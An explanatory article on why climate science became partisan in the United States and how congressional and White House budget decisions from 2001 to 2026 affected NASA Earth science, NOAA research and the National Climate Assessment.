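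*Defeating Kyoto* describes how these arguments reached Congress. The think tanks promoted a small group of sceptical scientists, some of whom had ties to the fossil fuel industry. After Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, these scientists found it much easier to be heard there, including at the House's 1995 sessions on "scientific integrity".

The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the method further back in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They follow a few prominent physicists who had worked on Cold War weapons and space programmes. Members of this group disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and the ozone layer before they turned to global warming. The subjects had little in common scientifically, but the evidence on each strengthened the case for regulation. Oreskes and Conway conclude that the physicists saw environmental regulation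 as a step towards socialism. If so, industry money helped spread their arguments but does not fully explain why they made them.

The timing of the campaign also suggests that its main target was policy. Elsasser and Dunlap say it was most active when major climate legislation or a treaty looked close. People with purely scientific doubts about climate research would have had less reason to step up their efforts at those times.

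All this is strong evidence that a campaign took place and good evidence of its purpose. It is much weaker evidence of how many minds the campaign changed, because think tanks were publishing these arguments while party leaders were changing their positions and cable television was expanding. Comparing countries helps a little. Swanson quotes a finding that ideology predicts people's climate views more strongly where the movement against climate science is stronger and better organized. That fits the idea that campaigns cause division, but campaigners may also do best where conservatives are already receptive.

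### Party leaders and their voters

Few people have the time to assess climate science themselves, so many adopt the view of politicians they trust. Political scientists call the signals that leaders send "elite cues". In 2012, Robert Brulle and colleagues tested the influence of these cues by combining 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 on Americans' concern about climate change. Politicians' statements and votes, along with the state of the economy, explained changes in concern far better than extreme weather or new scientific information did.

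The Green New Deal, a set of climate and jobs policies that Democrats promoted from late 2018, is a simpler example. Rode and Ditto (2021) describe surveys in which liberals and conservatives both supported it at first. Conservatives then turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media, while liberals grew more enthusiastic. The timing suggests that conservatives were reacting at least partly to what their own side said about the plan. They may also have disliked what they learned about the policies themselves.

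Cues from political leaders do not always work as intended. Swanson cites research in which more denial of climate change by leaders provoked a backlash. Voters' trust in their leaders also cannot explain why those leaders took up a position. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, held views on taxes and regulation close to those of American Republicans, yet she treated global warming as a serious problem in a well-known 1988 speech.

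### Would any big issue have divided the parties?

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on many subjects since the 1980s, and climate may have been just one of them. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011) describes the climate split as closely tied to this broader polarization. Hamilton, Hartter and Saito point out that climate opinion now tracks party and ideology so closely that all three could be measures of the same thing.

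General polarization doesn't fully explain the party gap on climate, which is larger than the gap on most other major issues. In the 2023 Pew poll, Americans said whether each of 21 goals should be a top priority for government. The widest party gaps were on protecting the environment, at 47 points, and dealing with climate change, at 46. The next widest was about ten points smaller. The result was less extreme in a 2023 Gallup poll on 24 issues, where an environmental question tied with healthcare for the widest gap.

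The political scientist Deborah Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. AI Impacts reports that the party gap in concern about the quality of the environment was similar to the gap on illegal immigration, the most divisive of the other issues. The gap on global warming was about twice as large.

In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change, and compared the answers of the political left and right. The gap in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country. Seven of the 17 countries had no significant gap, including France and South Korea, though people there report about as much conflict between supporters of different parties as Americans do. Across the countries in the comparison, AI Impacts found no correlation between general party conflict and division over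 climate.

The Pew question measures people's willingness to change their own lives, which is quite different from support for satellites or carbon taxes. Still, the results make it unlikely that general polarization alone would have produced such a wide climate gap. Many of the other countries had a gap too, which suggests that people on the left tend to be more concerned about climate even where the division is much smaller.

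### Did environmental groups choose a side?

Heninger draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. He argues that belief in small government cannot explain why Republicans turned against environmentalism between the 1980s and the 2000s, because they already held that belief in the 1980s. He concludes that the cause must lie in particular people's decisions, including those of environmental groups, which could have kept allies in both parties but increasingly worked with Democrats. As voters came to see the environment as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians had less to gain from supporting it.

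The same principles can lead to a new position when someone proposes a new remedy, which weakens the argument about unchanged principles. A Republican could accept limits on sulphur from power stations in 1990 and still object to limits on carbon dioxide, which comes from nearly every car, factory and power station in the country. This would explain why Republican opinion changed in the 1990s without any change in the party's principles, but not why British conservatives reacted so differently to the same proposals.

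It is also hard to tell which side moved first. Environmental groups may have turned to Democrats because Republicans had stopped voting with them. After 1994, when House Republican leaders tried to weaken several environmental laws, the groups had fewer potential Republican partners. To show that the groups' choices caused the split, Heninger would need cases in which groups worked seriously with both parties and kept Republican support, ideally on issues as costly to industry as climate change. *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, calls Heninger's report interesting but says its flaws are serious enough that an academic conference should reject it.

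Heninger's comparisons are still useful because they show that an environmental problem need not divide left from right. But the split was not unique to the United States and the choices of its activists. Dunlap notes that the conservative governments of Stephen Harper in Canada and Tony Abbott in Australia also acted to dismantle environmental and climate science.

Of the possible causes, the campaign by industry and think tanks has the best evidence, because researchers can trace particular arguments from publications to congressional hearings. Cues from party leaders best explain how doubt reached ordinary voters, and general polarization probably made those cues more powerful. Environmental groups plausibly contributed too, but nobody has clearly separated their effect from the Republican shift at the same time.

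### Does disliking a remedy make people doubt the problem?

In 2014, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, then at Duke University, tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike its solution, a tendency they called "solution aversion". Their experiments on climate change, air pollution and crime each had between 120 and 188 participants, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014).

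In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century. Some participants then evaluated a policy that addressed the warming through government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated one that relied on the free market, such as new green technology. Campbell and Kay then compared how many people in each group believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees.

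Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those who had read about regulation believed the prediction, compared with 55 per cent of those who had read about the free market. Democrats' answers were the same whichever policy they read about. Since the prediction was identical in both versions, the difference among Republicans must have come from the policy or from chance.

The samples are small, so chance may account for part of the 33-point difference. If about 35 Republicans read each version, which is plausible for an experiment of this size, the margin of error would be about 21 points in either direction. An effect probably exists, but it could be far smaller than 33 points. Some Republicans may also have rejected the prediction to show that they disliked the tax, without changing what they believed.

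Liberals reacted similarly when the politics were reversed. In the crime experiment, participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to loosen or tighten gun laws. When the proposal was to loosen them, participants with liberal views on guns were more likely to play down how often break-ins happened. Campbell and Kay therefore argued that people's doubts depend on which remedies they find threatening, and rejected the idea that one party is simply more hostile to science than the other.

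Earlier researchers had reported that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after reading appeals based on patriotism and other conservative values. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Voit and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2026. In both of their studies, conservative language did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives. Voit and colleagues changed the moral language of an appeal, while Campbell and Kay changed the policy itself, so the replication does not directly test solution aversion. The result does suggest that describing the same policy in more conservative terms may achieve very little.

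### Which kinds of science do conservatives distrust?

If conservatives object to climate science because it supports regulation, they should be less wary of science that helps businesses make things. McCright, Dentzman and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The influence of political ideology on trust in science*. In a survey of 798 people, they separated "production" scientists, whose work leads to new products and technologies, from "impact" scientists, who study the harm these do to health and the environment. A University of Florida summary gives food scientists, industrial chemists and petroleum geologists as examples of production scientists.

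Conservatives in the survey trusted impact scientists less than liberals did and trusted production scientists slightly more. The differences were modest. Dunlap welcomed the result as support for the theory he had developed with McCright, but he called the study preliminary and asked for replications with more representative samples.

A much larger survey has since challenged half of the finding. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam asked 7,800 American adults about 35 scientific fields (CIDRAP, *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*). Conservatives had less trust than liberals even in fields that contribute to economic growth (University of Amsterdam, *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science*, 2025). The researchers' five short interventions to raise conservatives' trust had little effect.

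The gap in trust between liberals and conservatives still varied a great deal by occupation. It was widest for occupations that deal with climate change, while both groups trusted pharmacologists about equally. PsyPost's *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives but expert labels still matter* describes an online experiment with 1,054 American adults that found a similar pattern. Conservatives trusted every type of expert less than liberals did, but the difference was smaller for production experts, such as economists and agricultural scientists.

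Together these studies suggest that American conservatives are somewhat wary of scientists in general and especially wary of those whose work supports regulation. This general wariness is too small to account for the partisan gap on climate. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists is 22 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. That is less than half the gap in the Pew poll on whether climate change should be a priority, although the two questions are not directly comparable.

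Trust in scientists is also a poor guide to whether people will support funding them. These surveys asked whether people believed scientists, and Dunlap suggested that future ones also ask whether people would fund them. By the Democrats' calculation, the deepest research cuts in the Republican budget plan of 1995 would have fallen on programmes that helped industry develop new technology. This is production science, which conservatives supposedly trust more, but many Republicans thought companies should pay for it themselves.

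## What did the budget fights of 2001–2024 change?

The budget fights of 2001–2024 had little lasting effect on Congress's total funding for climate research, but they stopped or delayed particular projects. Congress blocked a new NOAA climate office in 2011, and the first Trump administration closed a small NASA research programme to new projects for about a year. NASA's Earth science budget fell most steeply under President George W. Bush, and members of both parties regretted the decline.

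The Congressional Research Service compiled the funding reported for the US Global Change Research Program from FY2001 to FY2013. The second row below adjusts those figures for inflation, using the same adjustment the Service applied to all climate spending. The figures use an older count than the earlier crosscut table, so the two cannot be combined into one series.

| Millions of dollars | FY2001 | FY2003 | FY2006 | FY2008 | FY2010 | FY2012 | FY2013 |
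|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money of the day | 1,728 | 2,078 | 1,691 | 1,864 | 2,195 | 2,506 | 2,463 |
| 2012 dollars | 2,219 | 2,577 | 1,917 | 1,989 | 2,297 | 2,506 | 2,415 |

The Congressional Research Service describes this funding as roughly constant, varying by up to 15 per cent in either direction. That is fair for the period as a whole, but funding fell by a quarter in the three years after FY2003. A change in accounting may explain part of that fall.

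### The Bush years and the ageing satellites

In 2001 the Bush administration announced a Climate Change Research Initiative to study the main uncertainties about the climate. In 2002 it merged the initiative with the existing research programme to form the Climate Change Science Program, according to the National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010). The focus on uncertainty suited the administration, which opposed binding limits on emissions. But the new programme also planned 21 reports assessing the science and put more effort into research that officials could use to make decisions.

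The new initiative grew from $41 million in FY2003 to $221 million in FY2005, while the older programme fell from $1,725 million to $1,692 million, according to a Congressional Research Service report by Simpson and Justus (2005). For FY2006 Bush requested $1,886 million for the two together, 1.4 per cent less than the year before. NASA's part would fall by $102 million, mainly because of changes to its budget for observation satellites, and NOAA's would rise by $57 million. The programme has no budget line of its own, so there are no House or Senate totals to compare with this request. By the later count in the table above, funding fell by 9 per cent that year.

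NASA's wider Earth science budget did worse, falling by more than 30 per cent after inflation between 2000 and 2006, according to the National Research Council's *Earth Science and Applications from Space* (2007), the field's first ten-year plan. Some decline was to be expected after NASA launched the last of the three main Earth Observing System satellites in 2004. But most of NASA's satellites had passed their intended lifetimes, and the agency had not planned enough replacements.

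The United States then had 29 spacecraft observing the Earth, with 122 instruments. The council expected the number of working instruments to fall by about 40 per cent by the end of the decade. SpaceNews reported that without new investment, the number of satellites monitoring the climate could fall from 29 to seven by 2017. If NASA's budget stayed at its lower level, the agency would have about $4 billion less for Earth science missions over ten years, enough to pay for 8 to 12 missions.

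Climate research suffered from cost overruns as well as budget cuts. NOAA's satellite budget was growing, but large overruns on a new generation of polar weather satellites used up the increase. To save money, the project's managers cancelled an instrument that would have continued long records of sea ice and ocean temperature, even though no legislator had voted against those measurements.

Members of both parties supported the warning. At a House hearing in February 2007, the Democratic chairman of the science committee, Bart Gordon, said the country risked "flying blind". AIP's *Grave Concern About Earth Observing Satellites at Science Committee Hearing* (2007) reports that Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that the problem needed attention. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, was less sympathetic. In a speech quoted in *Scientists to NASA*, he joked that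 a group of specialists had recommended more money for their own speciality, and said he had reversed some of the Earth science cuts made under his predecessor.

NASA's Earth science budget did recover. The agency requested $1.497 billion for FY2008, according to AIP's FYI, and had $1.76 billion by FY2012. Even so, a National Research Council panel rated NASA's progress on the 2007 plan as poor in 2012. The panel mainly blamed a lack of money and warned that the number of instruments in orbit could soon fall by a quarter, as SpaceNews reported. The lasting effect was a delay in replacing old satellites. The delay did less harm than scientists had feared, partly because the three main satellites of the Earth Observing System kept working into the 2020s.

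### The votes of 2011

Republicans won back the House in the 2010 elections. In February 2011 they introduced H.R. 1, a bill to fund the government for the rest of FY2011 at much lower levels. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, offered a one-line amendment that barred any of the bill's money from going to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

The House adopted it by 244 votes to 179. According to AIP's *House Considers Science-Related Amendments to FY 2011 Funding Measure* (2011), nine Democrats voted for it and three Republicans against, which means the other votes were 235 Republicans in favor and 176 Democrats against. In 1991, by contrast, more than 100 Democrats voted for the space station amendment that cut Mission to Planet Earth.

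Luetkemeyer called the IPCC wasteful and its science dubious. He cited emails taken from the University of East Anglia in 2009, which he said showed scientists manipulating data. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, replied that Republicans were trying to stop scientists from working because they might reach the wrong conclusion. Republicans put the sum at stake at $13 million, although Discover's *House of Representatives votes to defund IPCC* found conflicting figures. Banning so little funding could do almost nothing for the deficit, so the ban's main purpose must have been to reject the panel's findings.

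Hall, who now chaired the science committee, offered a separate amendment to stop NOAA from creating a Climate Service. NOAA wanted to combine its climate work in one office that would provide information to businesses, local governments and the public, much as the National Weather Service provides forecasts. The House adopted the amendment 233 to 187.

Hall presented this as a way to protect research. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Hall Applauds Passage of Funding Bill*, he said the new office would take so much from NOAA Research that it would be "essentially gutting fundamental research". He also said the reorganization could distract NOAA from preventing a gap in its polar satellite data, which is consistent with the concern he had expressed in 2007. The amendment did not reduce NOAA's budget.

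His argument had some merit, because research can suffer when it competes with daily services for the same manager's attention. NOAA proposed to spend $346 million on the Climate Service in FY2012, much of it on existing research that would move into an office designed to serve the public. Other Republicans objected to the subject itself. At a hearing in June, Andy Harris of Maryland said the service could become a source of "sensationalistic exaggeration, instead of science", according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Republicans Express Concerns with Mission-Driven Approach to Research*.

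Only one of the two amendments survived. H.R. 1 passed the House by 235 votes to 189, but the Senate rejected it by 44 votes to 56 on 9 March, according to Legilist, a website that tracks legislation. Its IPCC ban therefore never took effect. The ban on the Climate Service reappeared in the deal that funded the government for the rest of the year, according to Climate Change Psychology's *Budget battle torpedoes NOAA Climate Service* (2011). The same deal left the Environmental Protection Agency free to regulate greenhouse gases, which many Republicans had also tried to prevent. Democrats may have seen the Climate Service as a minor concession.

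The dispute resumed over the FY2012 budget. The Senate, which Democrats controlled, approved most of the Climate Service and the House approved none of it, according to the International Business Times' *Congress Rejects Request for National Climate Service*. The final law, in November 2011, again barred the service. Vastag (2011) pointed out in *Congress Kills Request for National Climate Service* that NOAA had asked for no additional money. The amount of climate data people retrieved from NOAA's websites rose by 86 per cent between 2009 and 2010, according to Physics Today's *Congress votes down National Climate Service* (2011).

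NOAA never set up the office, so most of its climate research stayed in NOAA Research. This avoided the disruption Hall had warned about, but it kept the work together under a budget line labelled "Climate Research", which later budget cutters could easily find.

Overall funding for climate research did not fall in 2011. NASA's contribution to the research programme rose from $1,123 million in FY2010 to $1,431 million in FY2011, or 27 per cent, in the same year that the House voted against the IPCC. The contribution from the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, fell 17 per cent, from $363 million in FY2010 to $302 million in FY2013. The FY2013 figure includes sequestration, the automatic cuts that applied to most federal programmes that year, but most of the fall came earlier.

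House Republicans kept voting against small programmes with "climate" in their names. In May 2012 the House voted 238 to 188 to end the National Science Foundation's climate change education programme, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change Education* (2012). The House attached the measure to a spending bill that never became law.

### Lamar Smith and the science committee

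Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, succeeded Hall as chairman in 2013 and held the post for six years. In April 2015 his committee introduced a NASA authorization bill that would have cut more than $300 million from Earth science (Samenow, 2015, *Massive Cuts Proposed To NASA Earth Science Budget Draw Protest*).

The American Geophysical Union estimated that the cut to NASA's Earth science budget, then about $1.77 billion, would be 18 per cent if Congress lifted its general caps on spending and 32 per cent if it kept them. The widely quoted figure of $300 million corresponds to the lower estimate. With the caps in place, the cut would have been closer to $570 million.

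The committee said the bill would "restore balance to NASA's budget" by giving more weight to space exploration, much as Robert Walker had argued 20 years earlier. Smith added that about a dozen other agencies studied the climate, while only NASA explored space. The first half of that argument is weak because NASA supplied 57 per cent of the money agencies reported for global change research in FY2012, more than four times as much as the next largest contributor. Many scientists at other agencies also relied on data from NASA's satellites, and Smith's bill did not give those agencies money to build their own.

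The bill did not become law, and Congress instead raised NASA's Earth science budget for FY2016 to about $1.92 billion, 8 per cent more than the previous year. President Obama had requested about $1.95 billion. The House appropriations bill would have provided about $1.68 billion and the Senate's about $1.93 billion.

Smith also used his committee's power to investigate. In June 2015, NOAA scientists led by Thomas Karl published a paper in *Science* on an apparent slowdown in global warming since 1998. They corrected for differences between temperature readings from ships and buoys, and most of the slowdown disappeared. Smith suspected them of adjusting the data to support Obama's climate policies, and in October he subpoenaed their data and internal communications. NOAA had already published the data and explained its methods, but refused to hand over the scientists' private discussions.

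Congress has a legitimate interest in how agencies produce influential findings, but scientists outside NOAA could test this one without reading the agency's emails. In 2017 independent researchers compared NOAA's revised ocean record with data from buoys, satellites and floating probes, and found that it matched them well. Responding to the subpoena took up NOAA staff time, and perhaps made some government scientists reluctant to publish results that might bring a similar demand, but the subpoena did not cut NOAA's budget.

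### The missions that Trump tried to end

Donald Trump's first budget request, for FY2018, proposed about $1.75 billion for NASA Earth science, roughly 9 per cent less than the year before. That was mild compared with the administration's later request to halve the programme in FY2027. But it named four projects to end:

- PACE, a satellite for studying plankton, airborne particles and clouds
- OCO-3, an instrument for measuring carbon dioxide from the International Space Station
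- CLARREO Pathfinder, an instrument for measuring reflected sunlight very precisely, also intended for the space station
- the two Earth-facing instruments on DSCOVR, a satellite already in orbit whose main job was to watch for solar storms

Deficit reduction doesn't fully explain the list. The last item would have ended the work of the DSCOVR instruments, which NASA had already built and launched, so it would have saved only the small cost of running them and processing their data.

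All four threatened projects survived. Congress kept money for them in FY2018 and again gave Earth science about $1.92 billion. The administration proposed ending all four again for FY2019. The House and Senate appropriations bills for that year each proposed $1.9 billion for Earth science, according to *NASA science and NSF do well in Senate spending bill*. The administration proposed ending PACE and CLARREO Pathfinder again for FY2020 and FY2021, but enacted Earth science funding had reached about $2 billion by FY2021.

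NASA launched OCO-3 in May 2019 and PACE in February 2024. CLARREO Pathfinder was still awaiting launch at the end of 2024. Congress rejected the first request to cut these projects while Republicans controlled both chambers, so a party's control of the White House and Congress did not guarantee that its president's cuts would pass. The projects were also easier to defend because each was a named piece of hardware. Supporters in Congress could see the threat in the budget request and write money for that item into the law.

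### How the Carbon Monitoring System ended and came back

The Carbon Monitoring System did not have that advantage. It was a grant programme, not a satellite or an instrument. NASA created it in 2010 on instructions from Congress, and it cost about $10 million a year. It paid scientists to turn existing measurements of carbon dioxide and methane into information that governments could use to check emissions and manage forests.

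By 2018 the programme had awarded about 65 grants of up to $500,000 a year for three years, according to Eos' *New Budget Bill Rescues NASA's Carbon Monitoring System*. Maryland used one to build a model of how much carbon its forests could absorb, and adopted the method as part of its plan to cut emissions. Other researchers found ways to trace methane leaks from city gas pipes, and Boston and Massachusetts revised their repair rules partly because of that work. The Forest Service used grants to test ways to survey remote Alaskan forests from aircraft.

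The programme's usefulness to policymakers probably also made it a target. Better measurements make it easier to tell whether countries are keeping their promises to cut emissions, and Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, in which countries made such promises.

The Trump administration proposed cuts to NASA's Carbon Monitoring System in its budget requests. Congress rejected the wider cuts to Earth science, but the FY2018 spending law it passed in March 2018 did not mention the programme. That May, Voosen (2018) reported in *Trump Admin Quietly Cancels NASA Research Verifying Greenhouse Gas Cuts* that NASA would let existing grants finish but would not fund new research. A NASA spokesman said the omission had allowed the administration's decision to take effect.

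Before news of the cancellation broke, a group of researchers learned that NASA would not review a proposal they had prepared in early 2017, according to George Washington University's *White House cancels NASA's Carbon Monitoring System (CMS)*.

The only reason NASA gave, as quoted by Dawn, was "budget constraints and higher priorities within the science budget". This explanation is weak, because the programme cost about half of one per cent of the Earth science budget, which Congress had just protected from a cut. The law did not mention the programme, but that did not require NASA to end it. The administration used NASA's usual freedom to allocate its money to make a cut that Congress had declined to make.

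Members of both parties objected. House appropriators voted in May to restore the money, and a Senate subcommittee did the same in June. Their instructions became law when Trump signed the FY2019 spending bill on 15 February 2019, after a long government shutdown. A week later NASA invited new proposals.

The rescue took about nine months, from the first news report to the new law. NASA cancelled no existing grants, but all new projects started about a year late. "I think we lost some momentum," George Hurtt, who led the programme's science team, told Eos, though he was delighted to have the programme back. The delay was worst for researchers who needed a new grant that year, and the programme's annual budget would not have shown how many of them moved on to other work.

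The rescue also depended on publicity after a journalist noticed the cancellation, on the programme's users in state governments, and on timing, since the next spending bills were already moving through Congress. A programme of the same size with fewer supporters could have ended permanently.

### More money from 2021 to 2024

President Biden made climate change central to his domestic programme and asked for more research money. For FY2023 he requested about $2.41 billion for NASA Earth science, and Congress provided about $2.2 billion, more than in any Trump year but well short of the request. Because Congress gave NASA Earth science more than Trump requested and less than Biden requested, its funding changed much less than the requests did.

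The government-wide crosscut suggests a larger boom, but relabelling probably explains much of it. NASA's contribution rose by only 11 per cent after inflation between FY2020 and FY2023. The growth also stopped in FY2024, when Congress cut NASA's Science account.

Some evidence suggests that the new money tied climate research more closely to the Democrats. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Biden's main climate law, included funds for NOAA's research and forecasting alongside much larger subsidies for clean energy, and it passed without any Republican votes. Anyone who wanted to repeal the law could therefore treat the research as part of the same package. But most research money still came through the annual spending bills, which passed with votes from both parties. Republicans had also tried to cut climate research long before Biden took office, so his increases can't have started their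 opposition.

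## What happened to NASA Earth science and NOAA research in 2025 and 2026?

Congress refused most of the climate research cuts that President Trump requested for FY2026 and kept funding for NASA's Earth science and NOAA's climate and ocean research close to earlier levels. The administration did more damage through actions that needed no vote. It stopped work on the National Climate Assessment, cancelled research grants, held up money for some NASA missions and tried to break up a leading climate laboratory. The FY2027 budget was still unsettled at the start of December 2026.

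### How Congress answered the FY2026 request

For FY2026, the president asked Congress to cut NASA's Science account by about 47 per cent and end 55 missions. He also asked it to close NOAA Research, move a small part of its work elsewhere and end the rest.

Republicans controlled both chambers, but neither accepted Trump's proposals. Zhang (2025), in *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*, reported that House appropriators proposed an 18 per cent cut to NASA Science, with only Republican support. Senators from both parties proposed almost no cut and rejected the plan to end the 55 missions. Both chambers' bills kept NOAA Research. The Senate committee was open to moving some NOAA programmes, but complained that the administration had not supplied detailed plans.

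The final law, in January 2026, was much closer to the Senate's bill. It cut NASA Science by 1.1 per cent, and Earth science by 1.9 per cent from its FY2024 level, according to *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026). NOAA received about $6.17 billion, roughly the same as before, and its climate and ocean research stayed near the FY2024 level. The president had also wanted to cut the Energy Department's biological and environmental research, which includes climate modelling, by more than half, but Congress cut it by less than 2 per cent.

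The law did give the president one change he wanted at NOAA, moving most weather research from NOAA Research to the National Weather Service. That may bring researchers closer to the forecasters who use their work. It also leaves NOAA Research with mainly climate and ocean programmes, so a future Congress could cut the office with less risk to storm forecasts, and its defenders would lose one of their best arguments against cuts.

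Smaller programmes attracted less attention. The budget request would have ended greenhouse gas measurements at NIST, and neither committee's report commented on the plan. In 2018, the first Trump administration relied on a similar omission to close NASA's Carbon Monitoring System to new projects.

Congress also tried to restrict how the administration used the money. The law barred NSF from cutting any of its research directorates by more than 5 per cent from the FY2024 level. In an accompanying report, lawmakers told the Energy Department not to cancel grants merely because they no longer matched its priorities. Such reports are not binding, so the NSF limit is the stronger protection.

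### The unfinished FY2027 budget

In April 2026 the president again asked Congress to close NOAA Research and to cut NASA Science by nearly half. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Marcia Smith, 2026) gives the competing figures for NASA. The FY2026 Science figure is the amount OMB released to the agency.

| Billions of dollars | All of NASA | NASA Science |
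|---|---|---|
| FY2026 level | 24.44 | 7.25 |
| President's FY2027 request | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| House committee bill, May 2026 | 24.4 | 6.0 |
| Senate draft, November 2026 | 24.87 | 7.43 |

The House committee kept NASA's total almost unchanged but cut science by more than $1.2 billion. About two thirds of the cut came from Earth science, which would receive $1.325 billion, compared with $2.15 billion in FY2026 and $1.02 billion in the president's request. Earth science would lose about 38 per cent, and NASA's other sciences together about 8 per cent.

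The president's request was harsher than the House bill but more even, cutting Earth science by 53 per cent and the rest by about 44 per cent. House appropriators therefore protected most of NASA from the president's cuts but singled out Earth science more than he did. House Republicans made a similar choice in 1995, when they took money from Mission to Planet Earth and restored other NASA projects.

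The committee approved the bill on 13 May on a party-line vote. According to Smith, Democrats opposed it because of provisions in the sections on the Commerce and Justice departments. They had also objected earlier to the $6 billion for NASA Science, so research funding played some part, though a smaller one. The bill also funds federal prosecutors, the census and space exploration, so the vote is poor evidence of what its opponents think about satellites.

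On 12 November the Senate committee released a draft that would give NASA Science about 2.5 per cent more than in FY2026. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supported NASA's study of the Earth as well as of space, and weather and climate research at other agencies. Alan Gerard, who used to work at one of NOAA's laboratories, writes in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026) that the committee again refused to close NOAA Research and would hold funding for most of its programmes flat or raise it slightly. The draft also keeps Sea Grant, which funds coastal research, and a programme that provides climate information to regional planners.

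The stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September funds the government through 11 December, largely at FY2026 levels. By 30 November the House had passed three of the 12 regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The main obstacles were military spending and Democrats' demands for limits on funding the war with Iran.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another stopgap so that the new majority can negotiate the final bills. Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House committee, wants to finish as many bills as possible before January, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026).

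The White House was also preparing for a delay. In late November, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), OMB sent Congress a list of exceptions it would need in a stopgap lasting until 31 March. A stopgap of that length would make the Senate's figures for Earth science more likely to become law, although Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

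### How a programme required by law stopped working

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 is still in force, but the programme it created, USGCRP, largely stopped work in April 2025. The administration removed the programme's federal employees from their positions on 8 April, according to *Why Trump axed the Global Change Research Program* (Waldman, 2025). NASA also cancelled its contract with ICF International, the consulting firm that supplied most of the coordination office's staff. S&P Global (2026) puts the value of the contract at $33.9 million.

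Later that month the administration dismissed the volunteers writing the Sixth National Climate Assessment. About 400 of them received an email saying the government was re-evaluating the report's scope, according to Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026). That summer the administration took the Fifth Assessment, published in 2023, off the government's website.

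Congress had not voted for any of this, but USGCRP has no budget of its own to pay for the plans and assessments that the act requires. In August 2022 its coordination office had 25 contractors and three employees on loan from agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Cancelling a single contract could therefore remove most of the people who organized the work without changing the program's legal duties.

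Supporters of the programme also could not sue over a missed deadline, because the Sixth Assessment was not legally due until 2027. Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment* gives the planned publication date as 2028, so the assessment would have been late even if its authors had kept their posts.

An earlier delay to the National Climate Assessment had led to a lawsuit. The first assessment came out in 2000, and when the second was overdue, a federal court in California ruled that the government had broken the law and ordered it to comply. The second assessment appeared in 2009. A court can make the government produce a report, but this is slow, and a judge is unlikely to choose who writes it.

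In December 2025 the administration invited a small new group of researchers, known for their scepticism about climate change, to start work on the Sixth Assessment. According to Eos, the same group had written an Energy Department report that the administration used to justify repealing the 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. In July 2026 the White House confirmed that it would restore USGCRP. Its new director, Matthew Wielicki, is a geologist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem".

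The act's legal duties probably helped bring the programme back. The White House said it wanted USGCRP to fulfil "its legal mandate". President Biden had started a comparable assessment of American nature by executive order, which gave it no such protection. Trump revoked the order in 2025, and work on the assessment reportedly ended.

### The administration's case against the assessment

NASA said it was "streamlining its support" for USGCRP to comply with an executive order, according to the Presidential Prayer Team's *Administration Cuts U.S. Global Change Research Program Funding* (2025). This reason explains a smaller contract better than it does the removal of staff and the dismissal of unpaid authors.

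The White House later gave a broader reason, saying that USGCRP had long been "a vehicle for political agendas instead of sound science". This claim has a little support. S&P Global notes that some scientists thought one Biden-era assessment occasionally used language that favoured particular policies, though they considered the report as a whole rigorous.

The administration's best scientific argument concerns the Fifth Assessment's projections, some of which assume that greenhouse gas emissions keep rising steeply for the rest of the century. On 25 August 2026, USGCRP proposed an amendment telling federal agencies not to treat those scenarios as likely or as business as usual. Earlier in the year, UN scientists had said a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible, according to *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (Frazin, 2026).

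Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agreed that the highest scenarios do not describe the expected future. But he asked the government to withdraw the whole amendment because it lacked a sound scientific basis and had bypassed the proper review. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, argued that the scenarios should be reconsidered in the Sixth Assessment.

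A group of state attorneys general also objected to the procedure. The public had 15 days to comment on changes to a 2,000-page report, and USGCRP did not promise to respond to the comments. The proposal also did not say who had written or reviewed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026). The attorneys general are political opponents of the administration, but Kopp made similar complaints about the review.

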